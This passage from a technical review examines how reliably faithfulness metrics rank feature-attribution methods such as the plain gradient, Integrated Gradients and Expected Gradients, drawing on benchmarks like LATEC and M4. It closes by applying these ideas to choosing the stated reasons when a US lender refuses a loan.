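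The signs of the attributions also matter. Gradient × input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative scores, and least-relevant-first deletion began with the most negative pixels rather than those closest to zero. Deleting evidence against a class should raise its probability, but confidence was already above 0.99 for 59 per cent of the images, so it could hardly rise, while incidental damage could still lower it. Both methods did worse than random deletion over the whole test set, but better on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less. The reversal is therefore partly due to the fact that probability cannot exceed 1, which makes it weaker evidence about the quality of the maps than it seems.

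### Three checks of consistency

The first check treats each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and asks whether the judges agree. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which divides the amount by which the images' rankings differ, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

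Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are random. When there are many judges and no ties, it is the average rank correlation between pairs of judges. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
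| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixel | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value exceeded 0.48, and that one owes something to the edge detector, which most images agreed in ranking low.

The next check tested whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. Without the edge detector, the average correlation was 0.47 to 0.67 for most-relevant-first deletion and 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel metric. The last check compared the metrics with each other by correlating, for each method, two metrics' scores on the same 10,000 maps.

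| Metrics compared | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Single pixel and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Most and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Most relevant first, random and average colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics do not measure the same thing. They also stress that testing one network on one task shows only that such metrics *can* be unreliable. They set the network's bias terms to zero, which is slightly unusual. In a ReLU network with no constant terms at all, the gradient stays the same along the line from an all-zero baseline to the input, so gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients for the logits. Gradient × input may therefore have done better here than it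 would elsewhere.

### Noise, settings or different quantities?

Low agreement between images is the least worrying of these results for anyone who wants to rank methods, because averaging cures it. If two single images agree with correlation $\alpha$, the average rankings from two batches of $n$ images should agree with correlation

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}.$$

Even with $\alpha = 0.13$, the reliability of an average is about 0.88 over 50 images and above 0.999 over 10,000. Averaging does not help someone choosing a map for a single photograph.

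The variation may not be noise, either. Psychologists usually have several examiners judge the same candidate, but here each image has its own maps, and a method may really explain some images better than others. Repeating the metric on the same image would isolate the noise. Tomsett and colleagues left out this test because the attribution methods and the network are deterministic, but the random replacement colours can differ between runs.

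Sensitivity to settings is a different problem, which testing more images will not fix. The plain gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition under one replacement colour and led under the other, even though both results are averages over the full test set. Both replacements can also produce images unlike the training data, as in other removal tests.

The correlations between metrics are harder to interpret, because a low score is good in least-relevant-first deletion and a high score is good in the other two metrics. If the single-pixel metric and least-relevant-first deletion agreed about quality, their correlation would be negative. The gradient's correlation of −0.11 therefore indicates slight agreement, although the paper presents it as further inconsistency. The positive correlation of 0.28 between the two deletion orders indicates a conflict, and DeepSHAP's 0.77 indicates a stronger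 one.

Even that conflict may have little to do with the maps. Some images are fragile: the network loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted, so its confidence falls sharply in both deletion orders. Fragility would produce a positive correlation between the two orders' scores for any attribution method, and would also make different methods' scores rise and fall together. Subtracting each image's score under random deletion before computing the correlations would remove much of this effect.

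### Fourteen metrics on eight image datasets

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) repeated these checks on a larger scale. It used 14 metrics and 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Most metrics again had low alphas and correlated weakly with each other. Alphas were generally highest on the two simplest datasets.

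The choice of replacement mattered less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Gevaert and colleagues compared average colours, random colours and blurring, and the correlation between two versions of the same metric ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. For most-relevant-first deletion, the average-colour and random-colour versions correlated at 0.85. The researchers conclude that different versions are largely redundant and recommend choosing one that suits the data. That conclusion is too strong, because these are correlations across images for one attribution method at a time, and they can stay high while the order of the methods changes. Stassin and colleagues compared rankings of methods directly and found correlations below 0.2 for some pairs of replacement values.

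Scores from the two deletion orders have strong negative correlations, which looks like the opposite of Tomsett's result. By the paper's definitions, a good map scores low in one order and high in the other, so the negative correlations could mean that the two metrics agree. The difference from Tomsett's result may come from which output each team recorded. Gevaert and colleagues used logits, which have no upper limit, so deleting evidence against a class can raise the score freely. If an image's logit moves easily, it would fall further in one order and rise further in the other, which would also produce a negative correlation without showing that either metric is right.

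They also ran the repeat test that the earlier study lacked, computing Sensitivity-N, the metric that deletes groups of pixels, 100 times on the same images. The results were noisy on large images because 100 random groups are a tiny sample of the possible ones. Deleting groups of image segments instead of pixels gave much steadier scores. This part of the unreliability is sampling error, which a better design can reduce.

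In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, an earlier version of the study, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) report that the gradient can do nearly as well as methods that need more computation, such as DeepSHAP, depending on the dataset. The gradient also passed the weight-randomisation test on all eight datasets. XRAI passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets, so a method that passes on one dataset may still fail on another.

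### Shuffled explanations of tabular data

The trouble might come from the thousands of interchangeable pixels in images. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) provide a useful comparison in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* because they used tabular data, with one synthetic dataset and four real ones. They explained linear models and small neural networks with Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, each with four kinds of baseline, but left out the plain gradient.

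The comparison used three metrics. The prediction gap, from *OpenXAI*, adds noise to the top $k$ features. Ablation perturbs features in order of importance and records how the model's performance falls. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's set of explanations with the shapes of the other methods' sets, and gives the best score to the method closest to the rest.

In their best experiment, they took the products $x_i w_i$ from a logistic regression on the synthetic data as correct explanations, then reassigned a growing share of them to the wrong inputs. A good metric's score should worsen steadily as that share grows. Ablation's score did, bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half the explanations were wrong, and the prediction gap went up and down.

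The prediction gap's failure is predictable. As in *OpenXAI*, noise moves a linear model's weighted sum by an amount that depends only on the coefficients. The features in a list of contributions taken from another row have, on average, the same coefficients as those in the right list. Shuffling should therefore leave the prediction gap unchanged, apart from the factor $p(1-p)$, which varies from row to row. This failure does not show that the metric is noisy, because the metric measures sensitivity and the answer key consists of contributions.

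On the real data, Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the metrics, but the winners they list show more agreement than that suggests. Ablation and the prediction gap chose the same top three explanations, in the same order, on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differed. They concede that bottleneck distance includes no criterion for what makes an explanation good, so it will probably pick a poor one if most of the candidates are poor.

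The choice of settings was a problem here too. For a network that detects spam from 57 features, one baseline for Integrated Gradients was best up to $k = 11$, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. With Gaussian noise and the chosen $k$, random scores did better than one of the real explanations.

### Consistent metrics that ignore the model

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turned such checks into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. It first makes small changes to the input or the network's weights that don't alter the predicted class, and checks that a metric's scores and rankings stay the same. It then makes changes large enough to alter the class, and checks that the scores change. The four results are averaged to give a mark between 0 and 1.

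The table shows the share of ranks that stayed the same after slight noise was added to the input. A metric that ranked at random would keep a third of its ranks on ImageNet, with three attribution methods, and a sixth on MNIST, with six.

| Metric | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Pixel-flipping (most relevant first) | 0.71 | 0.30 |
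| Max-sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Faithfulness Correlation, which deletes random groups of features and correlates the effects with their summed scores, barely beats chance. Because the groups and, in this experiment, the replacement values are random, it would probably give different rankings even if run twice on the same undisturbed image. In the paper's opening example, two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Correlation and pixel-flipping, disagree about the gradient, with one ranking it first of three methods and the other ranking it last. The images were digits pasted onto photographs, and on that dataset Faithfulness Correlation kept only 18 per cent of its ranks with six methods. The reversal could therefore be due to chance unless the example averages over many images.

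Entropy is perfectly consistent, but it measures only how widely a map spreads its scores and does not use the network. Overlap with an adversarial patch, which has the highest alphas in the study by Gevaert and colleagues, has a similar weakness. They warn that a method could do well on it just by highlighting areas of strong contrast, which such patches usually contain. The most reliable metrics can therefore be poor measures of faithfulness.

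Hedström and colleagues say that reliability does not imply validity, and their requirement that a metric react to disruption guards against the crudest cases of a reliable but invalid metric. A dummy metric that always returned the same numbers passed both stability tests but failed both reaction tests, scoring 0.5. Faithfulness Correlation scored about the same on ImageNet, at 0.48.

The requirement can also penalise a valid metric. MetaQuantus calls for a lower score after the weights are scrambled, but it recomputes the explanation on the scrambled network, and the new explanation may be just as faithful as the old one. If scrambling turns $3a + b$ into $a + 3b$, the gradient changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ and its infidelity is zero both times. Both scores are correct, but MetaQuantus would count the metric as failing to react.

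## LATEC: the gradient's rank on twenty metrics

One response to the unreliability of single metrics is to use many and average the results. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) does this with LATEC, a benchmark that grades 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics. The plain gradient ranks high on stability but below the middle on faithfulness and complexity.

### From scores to ranks

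LATEC covers images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent a shape by a set of points. For each type of data, it uses three datasets and three networks. Two of the networks are convolutional and one is a transformer, which uses attention to relate the parts of an input to one another. Some methods work only on some networks or data, which leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric, each scored on 50 inputs.

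Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six stability and three complexity. For each metric, Klein and colleagues rescaled the scores, took the median over the 50 inputs, averaged the medians over the nine pairs of dataset and network, and ranked the methods. They then averaged each method's ranks separately within each group of metrics. The table gives these averages, where 1 is best. The middle rank is 9 for images and volumes, and 7.5 for point clouds, which have only 14 methods.

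| Data and metrics | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, faithfulness | 10.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Images, stability | 5.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Images, complexity | 12.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| Volumes, faithfulness | 10.2 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Volumes, stability | 5.7 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Volumes, complexity | 14.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
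| Point clouds, faithfulness | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Point clouds, stability | 6.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Point clouds, complexity | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 10.3 |

Expected Gradients is Integrated Gradients with many baselines drawn from the data. On images it has the best average for stability and the second best for faithfulness, but it comes last on all three complexity metrics. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice because it is consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. On point clouds, however, the plain gradient does slightly better on both.

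### The gradient's profile

On images, the plain gradient's faithfulness ranks range from 6th on two metrics to 15th on insertion. Only LRP, Kernel SHAP and LIME have a worse average rank. Kernel SHAP and LIME were at a disadvantage because Klein and colleagues gave each of them only 10 perturbed samples per image, far too few to estimate separate effects for each image's 196 patches.

The gradient ranks third on all three relative-stability metrics and between 7th and 9th on the other stability metrics. This matches its results on $3a + b$, where it beat gradient × input on stability but lost to it on deletion and entropy. The faithfulness result is again unsurprising, because nine of the eleven faithfulness metrics replace features with other values, so the average mostly reflects how well a method measures contribution.

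Infidelity, which adds noise, ought to favour the gradient, but the gradient ranks only 10th on it. The preparation of the maps may explain this. Klein and colleagues kept only positive scores and rescaled each map, so that methods with different kinds of output would be comparable. For $f = 3a - b$, the gradient $(3, -1)$ has an infidelity of zero. Dropping the negative score and dividing by the maximum gives $(1, 0)$, and with independent noise of standard deviation $s$ the infidelity becomes

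$$\mathbb{E}\big[(I_a - (3I_a - I_b))^2\big] = (4 + 1)s^2 = 5s^2.$$

Dropping negative scores also discards pixels that may matter. In ROAR, the pixels with the most negative gradients were about as informative as those with the most positive.

The results for point clouds and volumes need careful interpretation. Two of the metrics remove whole regions of an image. The gradient ranks 14th on both for images but 2nd and 1st for point clouds, where one of them removes single points instead. For volumes, three of the faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods identically, mostly in the order the paper lists them. Three different formulas are unlikely to agree so completely, so the cause may be a software error or tied scores. Without those three metrics, the gradient's average rank on volumes worsens from 10.2 to 12.1, and DeepLIFT replaces gradient × input as the best method.

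### Do metrics disagree about the gradient in particular?

Klein and colleagues measured agreement with Levene's test, which compares how widely two sets of numbers spread around their averages. One set was the ranks that the metrics in a group gave to a single method. The other was what random ranking would produce. With $n$ methods, random ranks have a variance of

$$\frac{n^2 - 1}{12},$$

which is a standard deviation of about 4.9 for 17 methods and 4.0 for 14. The metrics count as agreeing if their ranks vary significantly less than that, at a significance level of 0.1. The table gives the share of the nine image settings (three datasets on three networks) in which they did.

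| Method | Faithfulness metrics agree | Stability metrics agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Occlusion | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average of all methods | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The faithfulness metrics agreed about the plain gradient in six of the nine settings, more than for most methods. For gradient × input they agreed in two, and chance alone would produce about one. The metrics disagreed more about gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion than about the plain gradient, so LATEC doesn't support the idea that metrics disagree about plain gradients in particular.

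The test is lenient, however, since a method can pass with ranks as far apart as 6th and 15th. It also compares metrics only within each group, but the gradient's results differ most between stability and faithfulness. Finally, LATEC omits the tests on which the gradient did best, which compare attributions with a linear model's known coefficients. The gradient could therefore be mediocre on every LATEC metric without contradicting its perfect scores in *OpenXAI*.

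### Metrics that resemble methods

In an appendix, Klein and colleagues find that a method tends to rank higher on metrics that work in a similar way. Occlusion ranks 3rd on region perturbation, a faithfulness metric that replaces whole regions of an image, much as occlusion does. It ranks 16th on pixel flipping and 15th on deletion, which remove the highest-scoring pixels wherever they are in the image. Occlusion gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so its scores don't show which pixel in a region to remove first.

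Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion give similar rankings. Two metrics that correlate attributions with changes in the output also give rankings similar to each other. Two other metrics, designed to fix faults in these groups, correlate negatively with them. One of these is ROAD, which fills deleted pixels from their neighbours to avoid giving the model unfamiliar images. Klein and colleagues conclude that an evaluation needs a diverse set of metrics, because a small set may contain several versions of the same metric.

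The negative correlation is awkward for their own average, which gives ROAD and ordinary deletion equal weight. If unfamiliar images distort deletion scores enough to need a repair, the unrepaired metric should not count as much as the repaired one. (ROAD may have problems of its own here, since Klein and colleagues report that its noise level needs careful tuning.)

### Complexity metrics cannot see shapes

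The three complexity metrics agreed about every method in every setting. Klein and colleagues found this suspicious because the metrics rated Grad-CAM and attention maps as complex, although these maps look compact and smooth. They traced the problem to the formulas, which treat an image as an unordered list of pixels. A map with equal scores on $k$ pixels and zero elsewhere has an entropy of $\ln k$ wherever those pixels are. Forty-nine scattered pixels score 3.9, while a solid 50-by-50-pixel square scores 7.8. The square therefore counts as more complex, although most people would find it easier to take in.

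The gradient ranks low on complexity because it spreads its attribution over many pixels. Its grainy appearance doesn't matter, since shuffling the pixels of its map would leave the complexity scores unchanged. Gradient × input has an advantage here because it gives low attribution to any pixel whose value is near zero.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks and found a second flaw. Its sparseness metric, which rewards concentrated maps, partly measures the resolution at which a method works. LIME scores whole patches and Grad-CAM often starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so their maps can seem more selective than a pixel-level gradient only because they are coarser. Expected Gradients ranked last in LATEC, but that result does not carry over to this study. Here the method is called GradientSHAP, and on a ResNet-50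 it has the same sparseness as Integrated Gradients, 0.616.

### What an average rank hides

Averaging ranks helps when several metrics are noisy measurements of the same thing, but when they measure different things, the average depends on how many metrics of each kind the tester included. If only the gradient and gradient × input are compared on $3a + b$, the gradient ranks first on the noise test and second on deletion, and gradient × input does the reverse, so both average 1.5. Adding a second deletion metric would change the averages to 1.67 for the gradient and 1.33 for gradient × input, even though the explanations stay the same.

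LATEC's stability group shows the same effect. Its three relative-stability metrics all divide the change in the attribution by another change, and for images the ranks they give any method differ by at most one. Yet they count as three of the group's six metrics. Counting them as one would move the plain gradient from second place on stability to joint fourth. Expected Gradients would stay first, but its average rank would worsen from 4.2 to about 5.8.

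Klein and colleagues reduce the danger by keeping faithfulness, stability and complexity separate and by publishing each metric's ranks and their spread, but the problem remains within the faithfulness group. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation, and averaging does not complete the specification. The plain gradient's average of 10.7 does not show that most of the metrics behind it test contribution.

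*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for images and text, shows another way an average can mislead. It uses five faithfulness metrics. The first is the fall in output when the most relevant features are removed first, and the second is the gap between that output curve and the one for removing the least relevant features first. The third, a consensus score, compares a map with the average of the maps that the same method produces for several networks. The others are infidelity and a test with planted patches. *M4* combines the metrics by converting each score to standard deviations from that network's mean and adding the results, with the sign reversed for infidelity. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50.

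| Metric | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Gap between the two orders (higher is better) | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Consensus (higher is better) | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
| Planted patches (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Combined score | 1.2 | −0.54 | −0.67 |

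Grad-CAM comes first only because of the planted patches, which all three methods found almost perfectly. Standardising turns the 0.002 gap between the highest and lowest scores into about 2.4 standard deviations. Without that row, the combined scores would be about 0.0, −0.5 and 0.5, and SmoothGrad would go from last to first. Ranking the methods instead would have had the same problem, since 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998 still become first, second and third.

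Li and colleagues also correlated the metrics across all their pairs of network and method. The score for removing the most relevant features first had a correlation of only 0.29 with the gap between the two removal orders. One reason may be that random attributions do nearly as well as Grad-CAM on the first metric (0.599 against 0.628) but score close to zero on the second (0.008 against 0.424). The consensus score correlated at 0.58 with the gap and at −0.59 with infidelity, and both figures indicate agreement because lower infidelity is better. Consensus is still not a good test of faithfulness, because an edge detector produces the same map for every network and would therefore score a perfect 1. The consensus score was almost unrelated to the planted test (−0.08), but every method scores close to 1 on that test, which leaves little variation to correlate.

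### Transformers and convolutional networks in 2026

Nishankar and colleagues tested eight networks, a ResNet-50 and seven transformers, on the same 1,000 photographs. They took the absolute value of every attribution, whereas LATEC kept only positive scores. On faithfulness estimate, which correlates attributions with the fall in output as features disappear, the plain gradient had the best score on four of the eight networks. In LATEC it was 11th of 17 on the same metric. The treatment of signs could explain much of this difference, but the studies also used different networks and removed different numbers of pixels at each step. The differences between methods on this metric fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.055$).

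Stability results differ too. LATEC ranks the gradient joint first on image transformers, but Nishankar and colleagues found it much less stable on a standard vision transformer than on the ResNet-50 (2.69 against 0.77, where lower is better). They used only max-sensitivity, whereas the gradient's high rank in LATEC comes from relative stability. Expected Gradients also did poorly on max-sensitivity, which suggests that its lead in LATEC comes from relative stability too. SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight networks, the opposite of the revised *OpenXAI* results.

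Klein and colleagues say that rankings typically carry over between networks, but Nishankar and colleagues disagree. They ranked methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, and the average rank correlation between two networks was only 0.35. The plain gradient's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box on 82 per cent of images with the ResNet-50 but on 58 per cent with one of the transformers, where a random pixel would do so on about 61 per cent. The two claims are partly compatible. LATEC's comparison uses averages over many metrics, which move methods towards the middle of the ranking and so make networks look more alike. Whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness, since a network may use the background.

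Faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods ($p = 0.57$). Nishankar and colleagues describe it as statistical noise because the scores of single images vary far more than the methods' averages do. But with 1,000 images and a standard deviation of about 0.23, the standard error of an average is only about 0.007 if the errors are independent. Some methods on the same network differed by more than 0.1, which sampling error of that size would not explain. The test shows that no method keeps its lead from one network to the next. The deletions were also tiny, at 224 pixels, or less than half a per cent of the image.

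Faithfulness correlation worked better with larger deletions in *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 methods and 17 metrics on models that process documents such as forms and receipts. The study summed the attributions within each word or image patch and deleted 20 to 60 per cent of these units at a time. Under these conditions, faithfulness correlation agreed strongly with several other removal metrics. The plain gradient and other basic gradient methods ranked lowest on most metrics, although many of the differences between methods were not significant.

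LATEC's faithfulness metrics never agreed about occlusion, but it was the best method overall in *DocXEval*. This may be partly because the *DocXEval* metrics removed whole words and patches and used the same replacement values as the attribution methods, so they altered documents in much the same way as occlusion does.

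## Reasons for refusing a loan: choosing a metric by its use

Benchmarks such as LATEC average over many metrics because nobody has shown which one is right. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a metric can be right only for a particular use, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show about the model. Their test case is the notice that a US lender sends to an applicant it has refused.

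### Three choices behind every criterion

Designing a faithfulness test means choosing which comparison inputs to use (such as copies of the original with some features removed), how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. Infidelity uses random perturbations of the input, computes the squared error between the change in output implied by the attribution and the actual change, and averages these errors.

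Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The eight criteria fall into three families.

| Family | What earns a good mark | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Scores that forecast or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | A large change when the top features are disturbed | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
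| Retained support and invariance | A high output with only the top features present, or little change when the others are disturbed | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls after deleting the selected features. Sufficiency measures how far it falls after keeping only those features, so a smaller fall is better. The area over the perturbation curve is a deletion test that replaces the deleted features with random values.

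These families do not separate sensitivity from contribution. The prediction gap and comprehensiveness both belong to the dependence family, but they score opposite rankings higher on $3a + b$ because they use different comparison inputs. The prediction gap adds noise to the top features, while comprehensiveness removes them. The scheme also leaves out tests that alter the model, such as ROAR, which retrains it.

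### One model, three winners

An appendix proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. The model has four features, each on or off, and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output to 8, 17, 18 or 19 respectively, a drop of 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The proof compares three attributions, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top two features of each.

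| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has zero infidelity because it lists the four falls exactly. Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency because they keep the output at 7 on their own. Features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness because the model outputs only 1 without them. The metrics disagree only because feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three features are on but very little when only feature 2 is on.

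Switching a feature on never lowers this model's output, so the reversals do not require an unusual function. Shanklin and colleagues chose the three attributions to produce these reversals. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks.

### An incomplete requirement or faulty instruments?

Metrics might disagree because their designers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness, because the designers share a concept that leaves details open, or because the metrics measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the shared but incomplete concept explains most of the differences among the eight criteria. All eight check a claim about the model against its outputs, which counts against rival concepts. The rewritten versions reproduce the originals exactly, so the criteria must differ in the quantity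 they define, not in how well they compute it.

They also argue, independently of the rewriting, that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which a bare list of features does not do. "Features 3 and 4" could mean that the prediction would collapse without them or that they are enough to support it. A list of scores could be a forecast, a ranking or a way of picking the top few features. Only how the explanation is used can determine which claim it makes.

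The argument against rival concepts is partly circular. Under the scheme, a criterion qualifies only if it evaluates the model by its outputs, which rules out in advance the view that a faithful explanation must trace the network's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues give that view as an example of a rival concept and limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied.

Other researchers attribute the disagreement to the metrics themselves. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), who concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Some disagreement is certainly error. Faithfulness correlation is one of the eight criteria, but in the experiments of Hedström and colleagues it kept barely more of its rankings after slight noise than expected by chance, so such a ranking is not meaningful for any use.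 Shanklin and colleagues accept that the three sources can coexist, but leave open whether the choice of replacement value for a removed feature is a matter of definition or error.

Every score in the four-feature model is exact, so neither more samples nor a better replacement value would remove the reversals. If a reversal does disappear when the tester takes more samples or fills in deleted pixels more realistically, error is the more likely cause.

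### What US law asks of a lender

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The rule does not require a specific number of reasons, but listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

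The CFPB describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons for refusing a loan. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

Both comparisons measure contribution relative to a baseline. The plain gradient would be a poor substitute because, with a logistic regression such as the one in *OpenXAI*, every refused applicant would get the same reasons. A person who had never missed a payment might read that missed payments were the problem.

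Shanklin and colleagues find from the law's history that requiring lenders to state their reasons was meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their records. A rule in effect since 21 July 2026 kept the notice requirements while removing liability for practices that are neutral on paper but have a discriminatory effect (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

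### The procedure from Wells Fargo

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. All of them worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent. They compare the refused applicant $x^D$ with a reference applicant $x^A$ whom the model would accept, and divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors. With two factors, factor 1 receives

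$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the effect of switching factor 1 from the reference value to the applicant's value, averaged over the two possible values of factor 2. With more factors, the method averages over every order of switching. The result is the Shapley value with a single baseline. For a linear model, it equals the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

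Nair and colleagues illustrated this with 50,000 simulated credit-card customers and a neural network used to refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.25. They grouped correlated predictors because mixing two applicants' values can otherwise create a combination unlike any in the data. For an applicant with a default probability of 0.294, the age of the credit record accounted for 59 per cent of the difference and credit inquiries for 36 per cent.

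Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the setting justifies, and conclude that the reference should sit close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, the regulator's example uses people who only just passed as the reference, and applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they missed. The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration uses the 75th percentile of every predictor, which gives a default probability of only 0.016.

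In the illustration, the applicant's log-odds are −0.88, the cutoff for approval is −1.10 and the reference is −4.12. The applicant differs from the reference by 3.24, but only 0.22 of that, or about 7 per cent, separates the applicant from approval. The rest is the difference between a barely acceptable customer and an excellent one.

Different reference groups near the cutoff can give different main reasons for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most. When they used the same model to compare the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used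 27 per cent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

### When two factors do harm only together

The lending setting does not determine how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

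One reason to split the joint effect is that it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the same way as deleting one patch at a time. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear harmless. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to argue for its choice, and they leave the procedure's other two components, judging and combining, to future work. The example also depends on the notice being short. If it listed four reasons, the most that the CFPB considers helpful, all four factors would appear.

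Writing the example as a formula shows where the gradient methods stand. If $h$, $u$, $d$ and $q$ equal 1 when the history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries are bad, and 0 otherwise, the increase in log-odds is

$$4hu + 3d + 2.5q.$$

When all four factors equal 1, the plain gradient is (4, 4, 3, 2.5), so history and utilisation are the reasons given. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (2, 2, 3, 2.5), as does the Shapley method. In this example, each gradient value equals the effect of correcting that factor alone, but only because the formula is linear in each variable.

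### Reasons and advice

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a single notice that serves several purposes. They do not say that reasons for a refusal need contributions while advice on what to improve needs sensitivity. The alternative they contrast with Shapley shares is the effect of replacing a whole factor, which is a finite change, not a derivative.

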